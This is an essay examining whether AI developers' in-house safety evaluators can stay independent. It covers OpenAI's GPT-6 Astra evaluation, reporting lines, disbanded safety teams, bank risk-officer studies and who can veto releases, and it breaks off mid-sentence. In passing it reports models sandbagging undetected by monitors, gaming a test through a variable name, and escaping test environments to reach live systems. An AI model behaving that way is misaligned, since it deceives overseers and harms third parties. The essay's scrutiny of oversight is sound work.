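# Can safety evaluators employed by an AI developer stay independent of it?

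## What an AI developer's safety evaluators do and what independence means

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models employ internal safety evaluators to find out whether those models are dangerous. The evaluators test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it stays within its instructions, and whether its safeguards work. Several developers have also published a safety framework, a set of rules for which test results require particular safeguards or a halt. An evaluator's results can therefore delay a product worth billions, even though the company that wants to sell it pays the evaluator.

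Developers also let outside evaluators test some models. But their own evaluators see a model first and usually have more access to it, and much of what the public knows about a model's dangers comes from these employees' work. How much to trust that work depends on whether they can reach and report conclusions their employer would not like.

### From the first test to the release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example of the path because the company published notes at several stages. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

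In early August 2026, evaluators spent a few days testing the unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, the evaluators built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack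 a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. OpenAI had held back parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it rated the model Critical. It declared the safeguards sufficient on September 1 and released the model two days later.

In this case the evaluators' finding delayed their employer's work and cost it money. Commercial pressure is any push from revenue, rivals or launch dates towards a more favourable or faster finding. It could still have affected nearly every step of the evaluation, mostly without anyone giving an order.

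A developer's safety evaluators choose which tests to run and what counts as a safe score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, covers four current tests of whether Astra could help an expert design a new biological threat. Three of them were new. Staff wrote that setting a threshold was difficult for each new test, and they settled on provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed on the safe side of all four. OpenAI was also retiring two older tests. It had a decent reason for retiring at least one of them, because some versions of the model had worked out how many right answers each question had from the name of a variable in the test environment. Astra scored zero on that test, so retiring it did not hide a dangerous result. Readers still have to trust that nobody chose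 the new thresholds with the launch in mind.

Time and effort matter because a test can only show what a model managed under the test's conditions. Evaluators try different prompts, tools and extra training to draw out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its results are only a lower bound. A shorter or less thorough test therefore makes a model look safer, so a manager can get that result without anyone falsifying data, just by keeping the launch date when evaluators need more time. Testing Astra is harder still because, in trials where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing.

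After running the tests, evaluators have to interpret the results. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Its threshold is 80%, the score that experts' most common answers would earn. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher score and treats Astra as High in biology, though an evaluator who wanted to avoid conflict could have defended using the lower one. Of the four tests for the High level, Astra crossed the threshold on two by raw score and three by adjusted score.

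Safeguards are harder to judge, because someone has to decide how much protection is enough. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and there are further layers of protection beyond those refusals. No test can settle whether that is enough. The governance researcher Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a pause is so expensive that those involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate.

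The last steps are settling the wording and deciding whether to publish. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card's section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and it removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". Later that month it corrected some health scores that were wrong because a test had been misconfigured. The new alignment text is more careful, which is to OpenAI's credit, but anyone who read the card on launch day read the bolder version. Outsiders cannot tell from the change log who argued for what.

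The evaluators advise throughout, but executives, and in some cases a board, decide whether to release the model, under rules that differ by company. Anthropic's process looks similar from outside. Before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its staff ran safety evaluations and attacked the model as a hostile user would, and outsiders attacked it too, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's head of product management described these checks to the press.

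### What independence means

In ordinary speech, an independent checker is someone who doesn't work for the organization being checked, which rules out its employees. The *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2024), published by the accounting profession's international ethics board (IESBA), distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind is the ability to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable, informed outsider to think someone's judgment was compromised. The code requires both only of accountants in outside firms, when they audit a client or do similar work. It requires accountants employed by a company to be objective, but not to meet either standard of independence.

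A workable definition is that a safety evaluator is independent to the degree that the finding, and what is done with it, would be the same if the developer had nothing to gain from a favourable one. This requires several conditions to hold at once.

Organisational position is about who appoints the evaluators, sets their work and can move or dismiss them. Personal objectivity is the state of mind that the accountants describe. An evaluator also needs freedom to report, so that the finding reaches the board, a regulator or the public without anyone else cutting it, and some power to have the finding acted on. An evaluator can easily have some of these without the others. An objective evaluator may have a manager who never passes the report on, and a team that answers directly to the board may grow so proud of the model that it stops looking hard for problems. Position also affects what others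 can know. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, noted that OpenAI's board, under the company's structure at the time, relied for its information on safety groups whose membership the chief executive controlled.

IESBA sorts the threats to objectivity into five kinds, and each has an obvious counterpart at an AI developer.

- Self-interest: a financial or other stake sways the judgment. IESBA's examples for employees include incentive pay. An evaluator who holds company shares gains if the launch goes well.
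- Self-review: people go easy on their own earlier work. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic went back through 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in 2026 and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real organisations' live systems. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment, so a company that had commissioned the tests was deciding whether the fault lay in the test or in its model. (In an assessment that September, Anthropic faulted the models' behaviour as well, so self-review need not end in acquittal.)
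- Advocacy: someone who promotes a position stops weighing it. Evaluators who write a system card are also writing a launch document. IESBA lets employees speak up for their employer as long as they say nothing false or misleading.
- Familiarity: long closeness makes a checker too trusting. An evaluator who has sat beside the training team for three years may accept its word that a strange result is a bug.
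- Intimidation: pressure deters the checker from acting objectively. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

IESBA's code gives three ways to deal with a threat: remove the circumstances that cause it, add safeguards that reduce it, or decline the work. For an in-house evaluator, the job itself causes the threat, and declining the work leaves the model untested, though the code does mention resignation for extreme cases. Safeguards are the remaining option, so the useful questions about employed evaluators are how far their employer can reduce these threats and how an outsider could tell.

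### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially banks, organise their internal checks using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is risk specialists who help, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the whole arrangement works and answers to the board. Schuett distinguishes the second and third lines by saying that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, while the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer.

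Most safety evaluators belong in the second line. Some are closer to the first because, as Schuett observes, the people who build a model often test it during training. A separate team may test it again before release, using questions the builders have not seen. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, which explains the 2020 version, says second-line staff can gain "a degree of independence" by reporting directly to the board, but treats them as part of management once they set limits and policies. By that standard, evaluators who choose thresholds and help design safeguards are clearly part of management. The IIA reserves full independence for internal audit, and bases it on accountability to the board, unrestricted access to people and data, and freedom from interference. The IIA's *Statements of Position* records that a new version was issued in July 2026, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates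 Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged.

Giving evaluators more power can make them less independent. Internal auditors stay independent partly because, as Mims notes, they may advise but may not take on decision-making authority. An evaluator who can veto launches helps run them, and then has past decisions to defend. One way to avoid this is to leave the decision with others but set the consequences of a finding in advance, as safety frameworks try to do. When OpenAI's staff could not rule out the Critical level, that conclusion triggered new controls under an existing framework. But anyone who dislikes the consequences then has a reason to try to influence the finding.

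### Why have evaluators inside at all

The case for in-house evaluators is strong. On August 7 Astra was almost four weeks from release, and people inside OpenAI were already working with it. An outsider who arrives just before launch is too late to prevent harm from a model during its development. Insiders also have better tools. OpenAI's staff could test a version of Astra that lacked the usual training to refuse, and they read records of the models' work closely enough to catch the flaw in the protein test. They went from first results to a public warning in days. Some of the material is also better kept to a few people, because the tests drew on unpublished laboratory data about bat coronaviruses and produced working attacks on a browser. Developers can share some of this with outsiders, at varying access levels, but each transfer takes time and adds a chance of a leak.

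However, the closeness that makes insiders capable also makes them easy to influence. Schuett lists ways in-house evaluations can mislead, and two of them don't require bad faith. The company may never run the test that matters, and researchers who want to ship may play down a worrying result without realising it. Part-time directors depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett concedes that even internal audit is open to capture, meaning that it can come to serve the people it checks. Caputo favours stronger protection but accepts that independent safety teams would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products.

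The case for insiders rests on their ability to find dangers, while critics doubt their willingness to report them. Replacing insiders with outsiders would sacrifice some of that ability for some more willingness to report, which is a poor trade if a company can protect its own staff well enough that they speak up.

### What would count as evidence

A finding is good evidence of independence when it harms the developer and brings it no benefit. Astra's Critical rating is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that can break a hardened browser is also an impressive product, and OpenAI introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Bad findings about behaviour or safeguards bring no such benefit. OpenAI disclosed on launch day that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Anthropic reported in Fable 5's system card that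 the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. These disclosures deserve more weight, though not a great deal, since both releases went ahead and Anthropic said that new instructions to the model had largely dealt with the problem.

Better evidence of independence would come from the evaluation process. It would show whether the evaluators fixed the threshold before they saw the score and whether an outside evaluator who repeats the test gets the same answer. It would also show how the drafts of a system card differ from the published text, how often executives overrule a warning, and what happens to the careers of the people who gave it. Companies hold most of these records and have little reason to release them.

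The public sees a biased sample of cases. Leaks, lawsuits and angry resignations reveal failures, while companies' announcements favour successes. People outside the company rarely hear about warnings that managers heeded at once, so that nothing happened, or warnings that evaluators toned down or never wrote.

Suppose, hypothetically, that evaluators at one company reach 100 worrying findings in a year. Managers act on 90 of them, eight disappear during revision, and two lead to public disputes. At a second company, managers act on ten, 88 disappear during revision, and two lead to public disputes. Outsiders see two disputes at each company and can't tell that only the first has an effective safety team. To distinguish them, outsiders would need a count of all the findings or a second measurement of the same models by someone with no stake in the result. Researchers in auditing and pollution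 control have sometimes had a comparable second measurement, so their results are better evidence on this question than another anecdote from an AI company.

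## Whom the evaluators report to

An evaluator's managers are best placed to change a finding without outsiders seeing, because they decide what the evaluator works on and with what resources, and they usually read the result first. A reporting line is the chain of managers from the evaluator's immediate boss up to the chief executive or the board. OpenAI is the best-documented case among AI developers, because it has changed its reporting lines several times since 2023 and former employees and reporters have described the effects. The best measurements of such effects come from banks, where researchers have compared risk officers of different rank before and during a financial crisis.

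### What managers can do without giving an order

An evaluator's manager assigns tasks, staff and computing time. Computing time matters more in AI than in most kinds of inspection, because testing a large model uses the same scarce chips needed to train the next model and serve paying customers. The manager also appraises the evaluator's work and recommends promotions. The manager decides whether to take a worrying finding to an executive, and executives largely decide what reaches the board.

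A manager who has to meet a launch date can make evaluators less likely to catch a dangerous model, even if the manager hides nothing and makes only reasonable requests. When an evaluator reports a worrying result, the manager may ask for a second run in case of a bug, which is good practice, but nobody asks for one when the result is reassuring. Suppose the test raises the alarm about a truly dangerous model in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. If the manager acts only on an alarm that a second run confirms, the chance of catching the model falls to 64%. If a third run must confirm it too, the chance falls to 51%.

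The manager evaluators report to can also lend the team's best engineer to the launch for two weeks. Evaluators notice which findings are well received. After a few rounds, they may start double-checking worrying results before mentioning them, and then even the manager doesn't know what the team has left out.

Managers without launch targets also ask for evaluations to be rerun, and sometimes they should, because false alarms do harm. But they have less reason to ask only when the results are bad. Every reporting chain ends with a chief executive who is responsible for both safety and sales, so no employee is entirely free of the conflict. Companies differ in how many levels of management a finding passes through before it reaches someone responsible for the launch, and in whether evaluators can also report it without going through that person.

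### Superalignment and the promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control future AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team did research rather than test products for release, but its history shows how much power comes from controlling a team's budget. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over four years.

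OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The team's computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI's public four-year promise therefore depended on how much computing power a few executives thought they could spare each quarter. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

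A later investigation by The New Yorker, which Tech Brew summarised in 2026, put the team's share lower, at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The pledge was worded so loosely that OpenAI's executives could decide what it required, and the team had no way to enforce its own reading. It covered only the computing power that the company had secured by July 2023, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. At 5% a year, if OpenAI's total capacity had doubled every year, the team's share would have shrunk to about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year without OpenAI breaking the pledge. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, and it expected many teams to contribute, so executives could have counted other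 teams' work toward the pledge.

Superalignment also depended heavily on one person. Its co-leader Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on the board. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after that, and sources told Kahn that nobody else on the team had enough standing in the company to argue successfully for more chips. One source said instead that the shortage had existed from the start.

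In May 2024 Sutskever and the other co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Most of this comes from anonymous people with a grievance. Researchers at every AI company want more chips than they get, and executives may have refused other teams just as often. But this is more than an ordinary budget complaint, because OpenAI publicly pledged a figure that outsiders can compare with the accounts, and none of Kahn's sources thought the company had come near it.

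### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they wanted less theory about future systems and more testing of the models then in development, with "a very tight feedback loop". Over the next two years, OpenAI dissolved two more teams whose work included safety.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and the company broke up the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic researchers moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage did not say where the others were going. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, had already told Fortune (2024) that the staff working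 on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16 and were "being increasingly marginalized".

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a team whose stated purpose was to keep the company's AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. OpenAI gave the team's members other roles and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). Achiam announced five months later that he was leaving.

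Neither of these teams ran OpenAI's main tests for dangerous abilities, so the company could have closed both and still tested its models as strictly as before. Critics often overstate the case by citing the closures as evidence that OpenAI has been getting rid of its safety checks. The closures do show how little protection a specialist team has when its purpose conflicts with its managers' priorities or stops interesting them. Executives can give everyone a new boss and a new job without dismissing anybody, and an evaluator who has watched this happen to colleagues has a reason to choose disagreements carefully.

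### The 2026 merger and the Preparedness team

In late 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness to test for dangerous abilities. In July 2024 it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. The next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become what Candela called "an intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A former senior employee told the newsletter's author that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". A spokesperson said that by April 2025 OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams that dealt with capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness in early 2026.

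A bigger change came in July 2026, the week OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. Zeff, reporting for Wired, saw a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Under her, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who had held the job since 2024 and left the company. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

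Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A worrying result therefore goes from the evaluator to a team lead, then to Jain, Glaese and Chen, before it reaches the chief executive. Glaese and Chen are also responsible for research, so the result reaches someone with a stake in the model's progress soon after it leaves the safety teams.

The Financial Times then reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after its models escaped a test environment and attacked the Hugging Face platform. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) gives both this account and OpenAI's reply. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over the work by subject, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to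 have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, "our head of safety". According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed Preparedness. Engadget apologised for its earlier story, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

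The two accounts differ over the word "disbanded", but in both, several senior people divide the work by subject, and neither mentions a new head of Preparedness. OpenAI's version is more reassuring in one respect, because it keeps those people inside the safety organisation, whereas "existing teams" in the other account could mean teams that build models or products. But OpenAI's statement covers only the leaders and leaves open who manages the evaluators under them.

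Losing a dedicated head matters whichever version is right. Someone whose only job is catastrophic risk can notice that a model is slightly worrying in three areas at once, and has no other responsibilities to weigh against that concern. Jain can do this too, but also has to run the rest of safety. But three specialists may understand their own subjects better than one manager could, and OpenAI had already spread out the work in 2025, so the practical change may have been small.

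About a week after the reported split, evaluators under the merged chain of command delivered the finding that led OpenAI to pause some of its work on GPT-6 Astra. This counts in the company's favour, but the finding was also good publicity for the model's abilities. A better test of the new chain of command would be a finding, just before a launch, that the safeguards had failed.

Evaluators at OpenAI also have a route to the board that does not depend entirely on these managers. In 2025 the company put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees whose leadership rotates every year. The board has its own Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member when OpenAI created it in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), so the committee included the executive it most needed to oversee. By September 2024 he had left it, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon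 University, was its chair. It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

So the evaluators' route to the board has become more independent of the chief executive, but their day-to-day reporting line has moved closer to the people who build the models. The reporting line probably matters more for most findings, because a committee can only consider what reaches it, and a manager decides weeks earlier whether a test gets enough time. The staff committee also depends on experienced people, and Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired it in 2025, left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

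### Where evaluators sit at other developers

Other developers have published less about their internal organisation, and their safety frameworks concentrate on procedures and committees.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties in the 2025 versions include seeing that the policy gets enough resources and telling the board about serious breaches. Nobody had a written duty to secure resources for OpenAI's Superalignment team when executives refused its requests for chips. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so the person who had to protect the safety budget also had a large stake in the research competing for it. Anthropic's evaluators work in more than one part of the company. In 2025 job advertisements, Anthropic described its Frontier Red Team, which studies what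 models could do in areas such as hacking and biology, as part of its policy organisation. That puts some distance between the team and the people who train models, though a policy department has its own interest in how the company looks to governments.

Google DeepMind has described the division of labour in more detail. Its reports on Gemini models distinguish tests that the developers run for themselves during training from "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model's development team runs for the people who review the release. This group keeps its test questions from the developers and gives them only general findings, so that nobody can train the model to pass. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes a Frontier Safety group that develops and runs tests for dangerous abilities. The group was part of a larger safety organisation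 under Anca Dragan, with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, as executive sponsor. A senior sponsor helps when teams compete for chips, but Superalignment had one too, and its position worsened when that sponsor lost influence.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) provides for reviews by company leaders and staff from engineering, product management, legal, policy and other departments. It does not specify who manages the testers. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI said it intended to give each major area of risk, such as cybersecurity or loss of control, an "owner". It did not name the owners or their managers.

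None of these documents states who writes an evaluator's appraisal, who can move an evaluator to another team, or whether the head of evaluation may speak to directors without an executive in the room. Companies could publish these facts without giving away technical secrets. Until they do, outsiders can't properly compare their reporting lines, and OpenAI's may look worse than the others partly because more people have described it.

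### Should safety staff work inside the development teams?

OpenAI says it merged safety and research to give safety more influence. Chen wrote in the memo that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made coordinating on safety harder. Chen told Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In August, Brockman similarly called for "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

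There is a serious argument for having evaluators work beside the developers. A separate team may first see a model after most of the choices that made it dangerous. Embedded evaluators can object to a training method in its first week, when it is still easy to change. They also hear about odd behaviour in conversation, long before anyone writes it down. Engineers don't confide in a team they regard as the opposition. In 2024, several safety experts outside OpenAI told The Information that keeping Superalignment apart from the rest of research might have been a mistake all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

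One argument for a separate safety team is that its disagreements with researchers are more likely to reach the chief executive. Suppose an evaluator wants three more weeks and the research team wants to launch. If safety and research have different bosses, neither boss can settle the dispute alone, so the chief executive has to decide and can be blamed for the decision. A shared boss can settle it without involving anyone higher up. The chief executive may then hear only an agreed recommendation, and the board may never learn that anyone disagreed. Merging the teams does make coordination easier, partly because fewer disagreements reach the top.

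Proposals for new institutions tend to favour keeping evaluators separate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which sketches how to make a single national AGI project safer, recommends a dedicated risk-monitoring team, separate from other staff, and a board of technical experts above the project. Nobody has tried this design, so the paper adds an argument for separation but no evidence that it works.

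Superalignment was separate mainly in name, so its shortage of chips is weak evidence against separation. The team had its own leaders and mission, but a research executive relayed the decisions about extra chips. The Information's report also noted that critics had good reason to doubt the structure that replaced it, which appeared to concentrate more power under Altman.

Both sides of the debate cite the speed of releases. For Chen it was a reason to bring safety closer to development. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October 2026 that its sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. If that is right, reorganising teams will not help much, since a separate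 team on the same timetable would be just as rushed. But his complaint also undermines the claim that integration solves the problem, because it came three months after the merger, although that is a short trial and most of his three and a half years at the company came before it.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating where evaluators work and who manages them as one question. The benefits that Chen and Brockman describe, which are early access, shared knowledge and a place in meetings, come from working closely with developers. Evaluators could have all of these while reporting to someone with no launch target. Google DeepMind's assurance tests are a partial example, since people outside the development team run them and the company's reviewers still get the results before release. Evaluators who work in one department and report to another can end up with little influence in either,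 and they may still come to like the developers they work beside too much to doubt them. But a manager with a launch target would no longer have the power to reward them for convenient findings.

### What banks learned from risk officers

Banks faced a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Their traders and lenders earned money by taking risks, and a chief risk officer was supposed to limit those risks while reporting to the same chief executive. Some banks made this officer one of their most senior executives, while others had a junior one or none. The crisis showed which banks had taken on more risk than they could bear. There is no comparable evidence for AI developers, because there are few of them and nobody has counted their near misses.

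Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more than 70 of the largest listed bank groups in the United States from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was an executive officer and among the bank's five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. Relative pay is a fair guide to whose objections a company takes seriously. The index also included the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

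The measure of danger was tail risk, meaning the average loss on a bank's shares over their worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during the crisis. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board with banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive. Starting from a sample of 372 American banks, it measures share returns and return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' investment) during the crisis. Banks whose risk officers reported to the board did significantly better, which mostly meant that they lost less. More familiar signs of good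 governance, such as the independence of the directors, mostly had no clear relationship with performance, and some had a negative one.

One objection is that cautious banks choose strong risk officers. A board that dislikes risk will probably appoint a senior officer, listen to that person directly and avoid reckless mortgages. The bank will come through a crisis well, but the officer may have had little to do with it. If so, a reckless bank that copied the reporting line would gain nothing.

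Ellul and Yerramilli deal with part of this objection. They compared banks with themselves over time, so a lasting culture of caution cannot explain the result, because it would affect all of a bank's years alike. They also used the previous year's score to predict the next year's risk, which makes it less likely that the low risk came before the strong officer. But neither method rules out a change in the bank's attitude to risk. If a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the risky assets, the data would show a stronger officer followed by lower risk, even though the chief executive caused both.

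Selection can also work in the other direction, making powerful risk officers look less effective than they are. Some banks appoint one because they plan to take larger risks or have just had a scare, so the true effect could be larger than the measured one.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's study is more open to the objection because it compared different banks in a single crisis. Its findings on ordinary governance weaken the objection slightly. If the banks that did better were simply well run, having more independent directors should also have been associated with better results, and mostly it wasn't. Caution could still explain the better results, because a board with many independent directors may be willing to take risks.

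Neither study is an experiment, and nobody has randomly assigned reporting lines to banks. But the studies use different measures and find associations in the same direction, and the mechanism is plausible. It seems more likely than not that rank and a direct line to the board have some effect themselves, although probably less than the raw comparisons suggest.

The strong risk officers in Ellul and Yerramilli's index were well-paid senior executives who were close to the decisions, so the bank results do not support separating safety staff from the business. By the same standard, OpenAI's structure looks weak, because its head of safety reports to a vice president who reports to the chief research officer. It would look stronger if the head of safety had the same rank as the chief research officer and reported to the board's safety committee. The evaluators could still work next to the developers.

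A direct line to the board may help less at an AI developer than at a bank. A bank's shareholders lose money when its risks go wrong, so directors who represent them want to hear from the risk officer. If someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. A board that thinks only about its shareholders could hear an evaluator's full warning and still prefer to launch the model. A direct line therefore helps most where directors also have a duty to the public, as those of the OpenAI Foundation do on paper.

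## Who can stop or delay a release

An AI developer's leaders may decide to launch a model even after a worrying test result reaches them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published rules about who makes that decision, and none of these rules allow the evaluators who ran the tests to stop a release on their own.

### Four powers

A company that promises its safety staff a say in releases could mean any of four powers. Evaluators with the power to advise give an opinion, which the decision-maker may ignore. Evaluators with the power to escalate can take the matter past a manager to a senior executive or the board. Some organisations also let their experts demand a written reason from anyone who overrules them. This doesn't stop a launch, but executives will probably think harder if they have to sign an explanation that a judge or director may read later. Evaluators with a veto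 can stop a release by refusing to approve it.

Some of these powers can be more useful than a veto. A head of safety who blocks a launch worth billions may be removed for it, unless the company protects them from removal. Asking for a written reason is much less risky, so an evaluator can do it every month.

The burden of proof also affects whether an evaluator can delay a release. If the developer may release a model only after someone has ruled out the danger, an evaluator with no veto can delay the release by honestly reporting that the tests were inconclusive. The same report would not delay the release if the developer may go ahead unless someone shows that the model is dangerous.

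### OpenAI

At OpenAI, evaluators' results go to the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of employees that oversees the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The group can recommend, for example, approving a release, doing more testing or strengthening protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then approves or rejects the recommendation, so the group can only advise. Caputo noted in 2024 that the chief executive also controlled who sat on such groups.

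The board's Safety and Security Committee can block a release. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. When directors make safety and security decisions, they must also consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not the stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over the restructuring, considers this the most important concession.

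This gives a veto to directors who don't run the company, though they can only veto what they hear about. Some of them know the subject well. The committee includes its chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, whose work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation spans two administrations, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

Someone who dislikes what a finding would trigger can also try to change the framework. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the leadership decides, just as with releases. OpenAI's April 2025 revision reduced the danger levels to the present two. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly disclosed that it was doing so. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish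 and to explain material changes publicly, though they can still weaken those frameworks.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), in-house experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release. Afterwards they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to have no financial stake in the company and to choose a majority of its board.

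The officer's duties include approving development and release decisions, which appears to give the officer the power to block them. The policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and no rule about who can appoint or dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can do both, the officer's power to block decisions is much weaker.

Evaluators get more help with escalating concerns. Their criticism goes to the board and the Trust along with the report, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted version. Anyone who suspects a breach of the policy can tell the officer or an executive who doesn't report to the officer. However, directors normally see the criticism only after the decision, and the breach procedure applies only to broken rules. Most arguments before a launch are about judgment, such as whether a safeguard is good enough, so an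 evaluator could lose one and have no breach to report.

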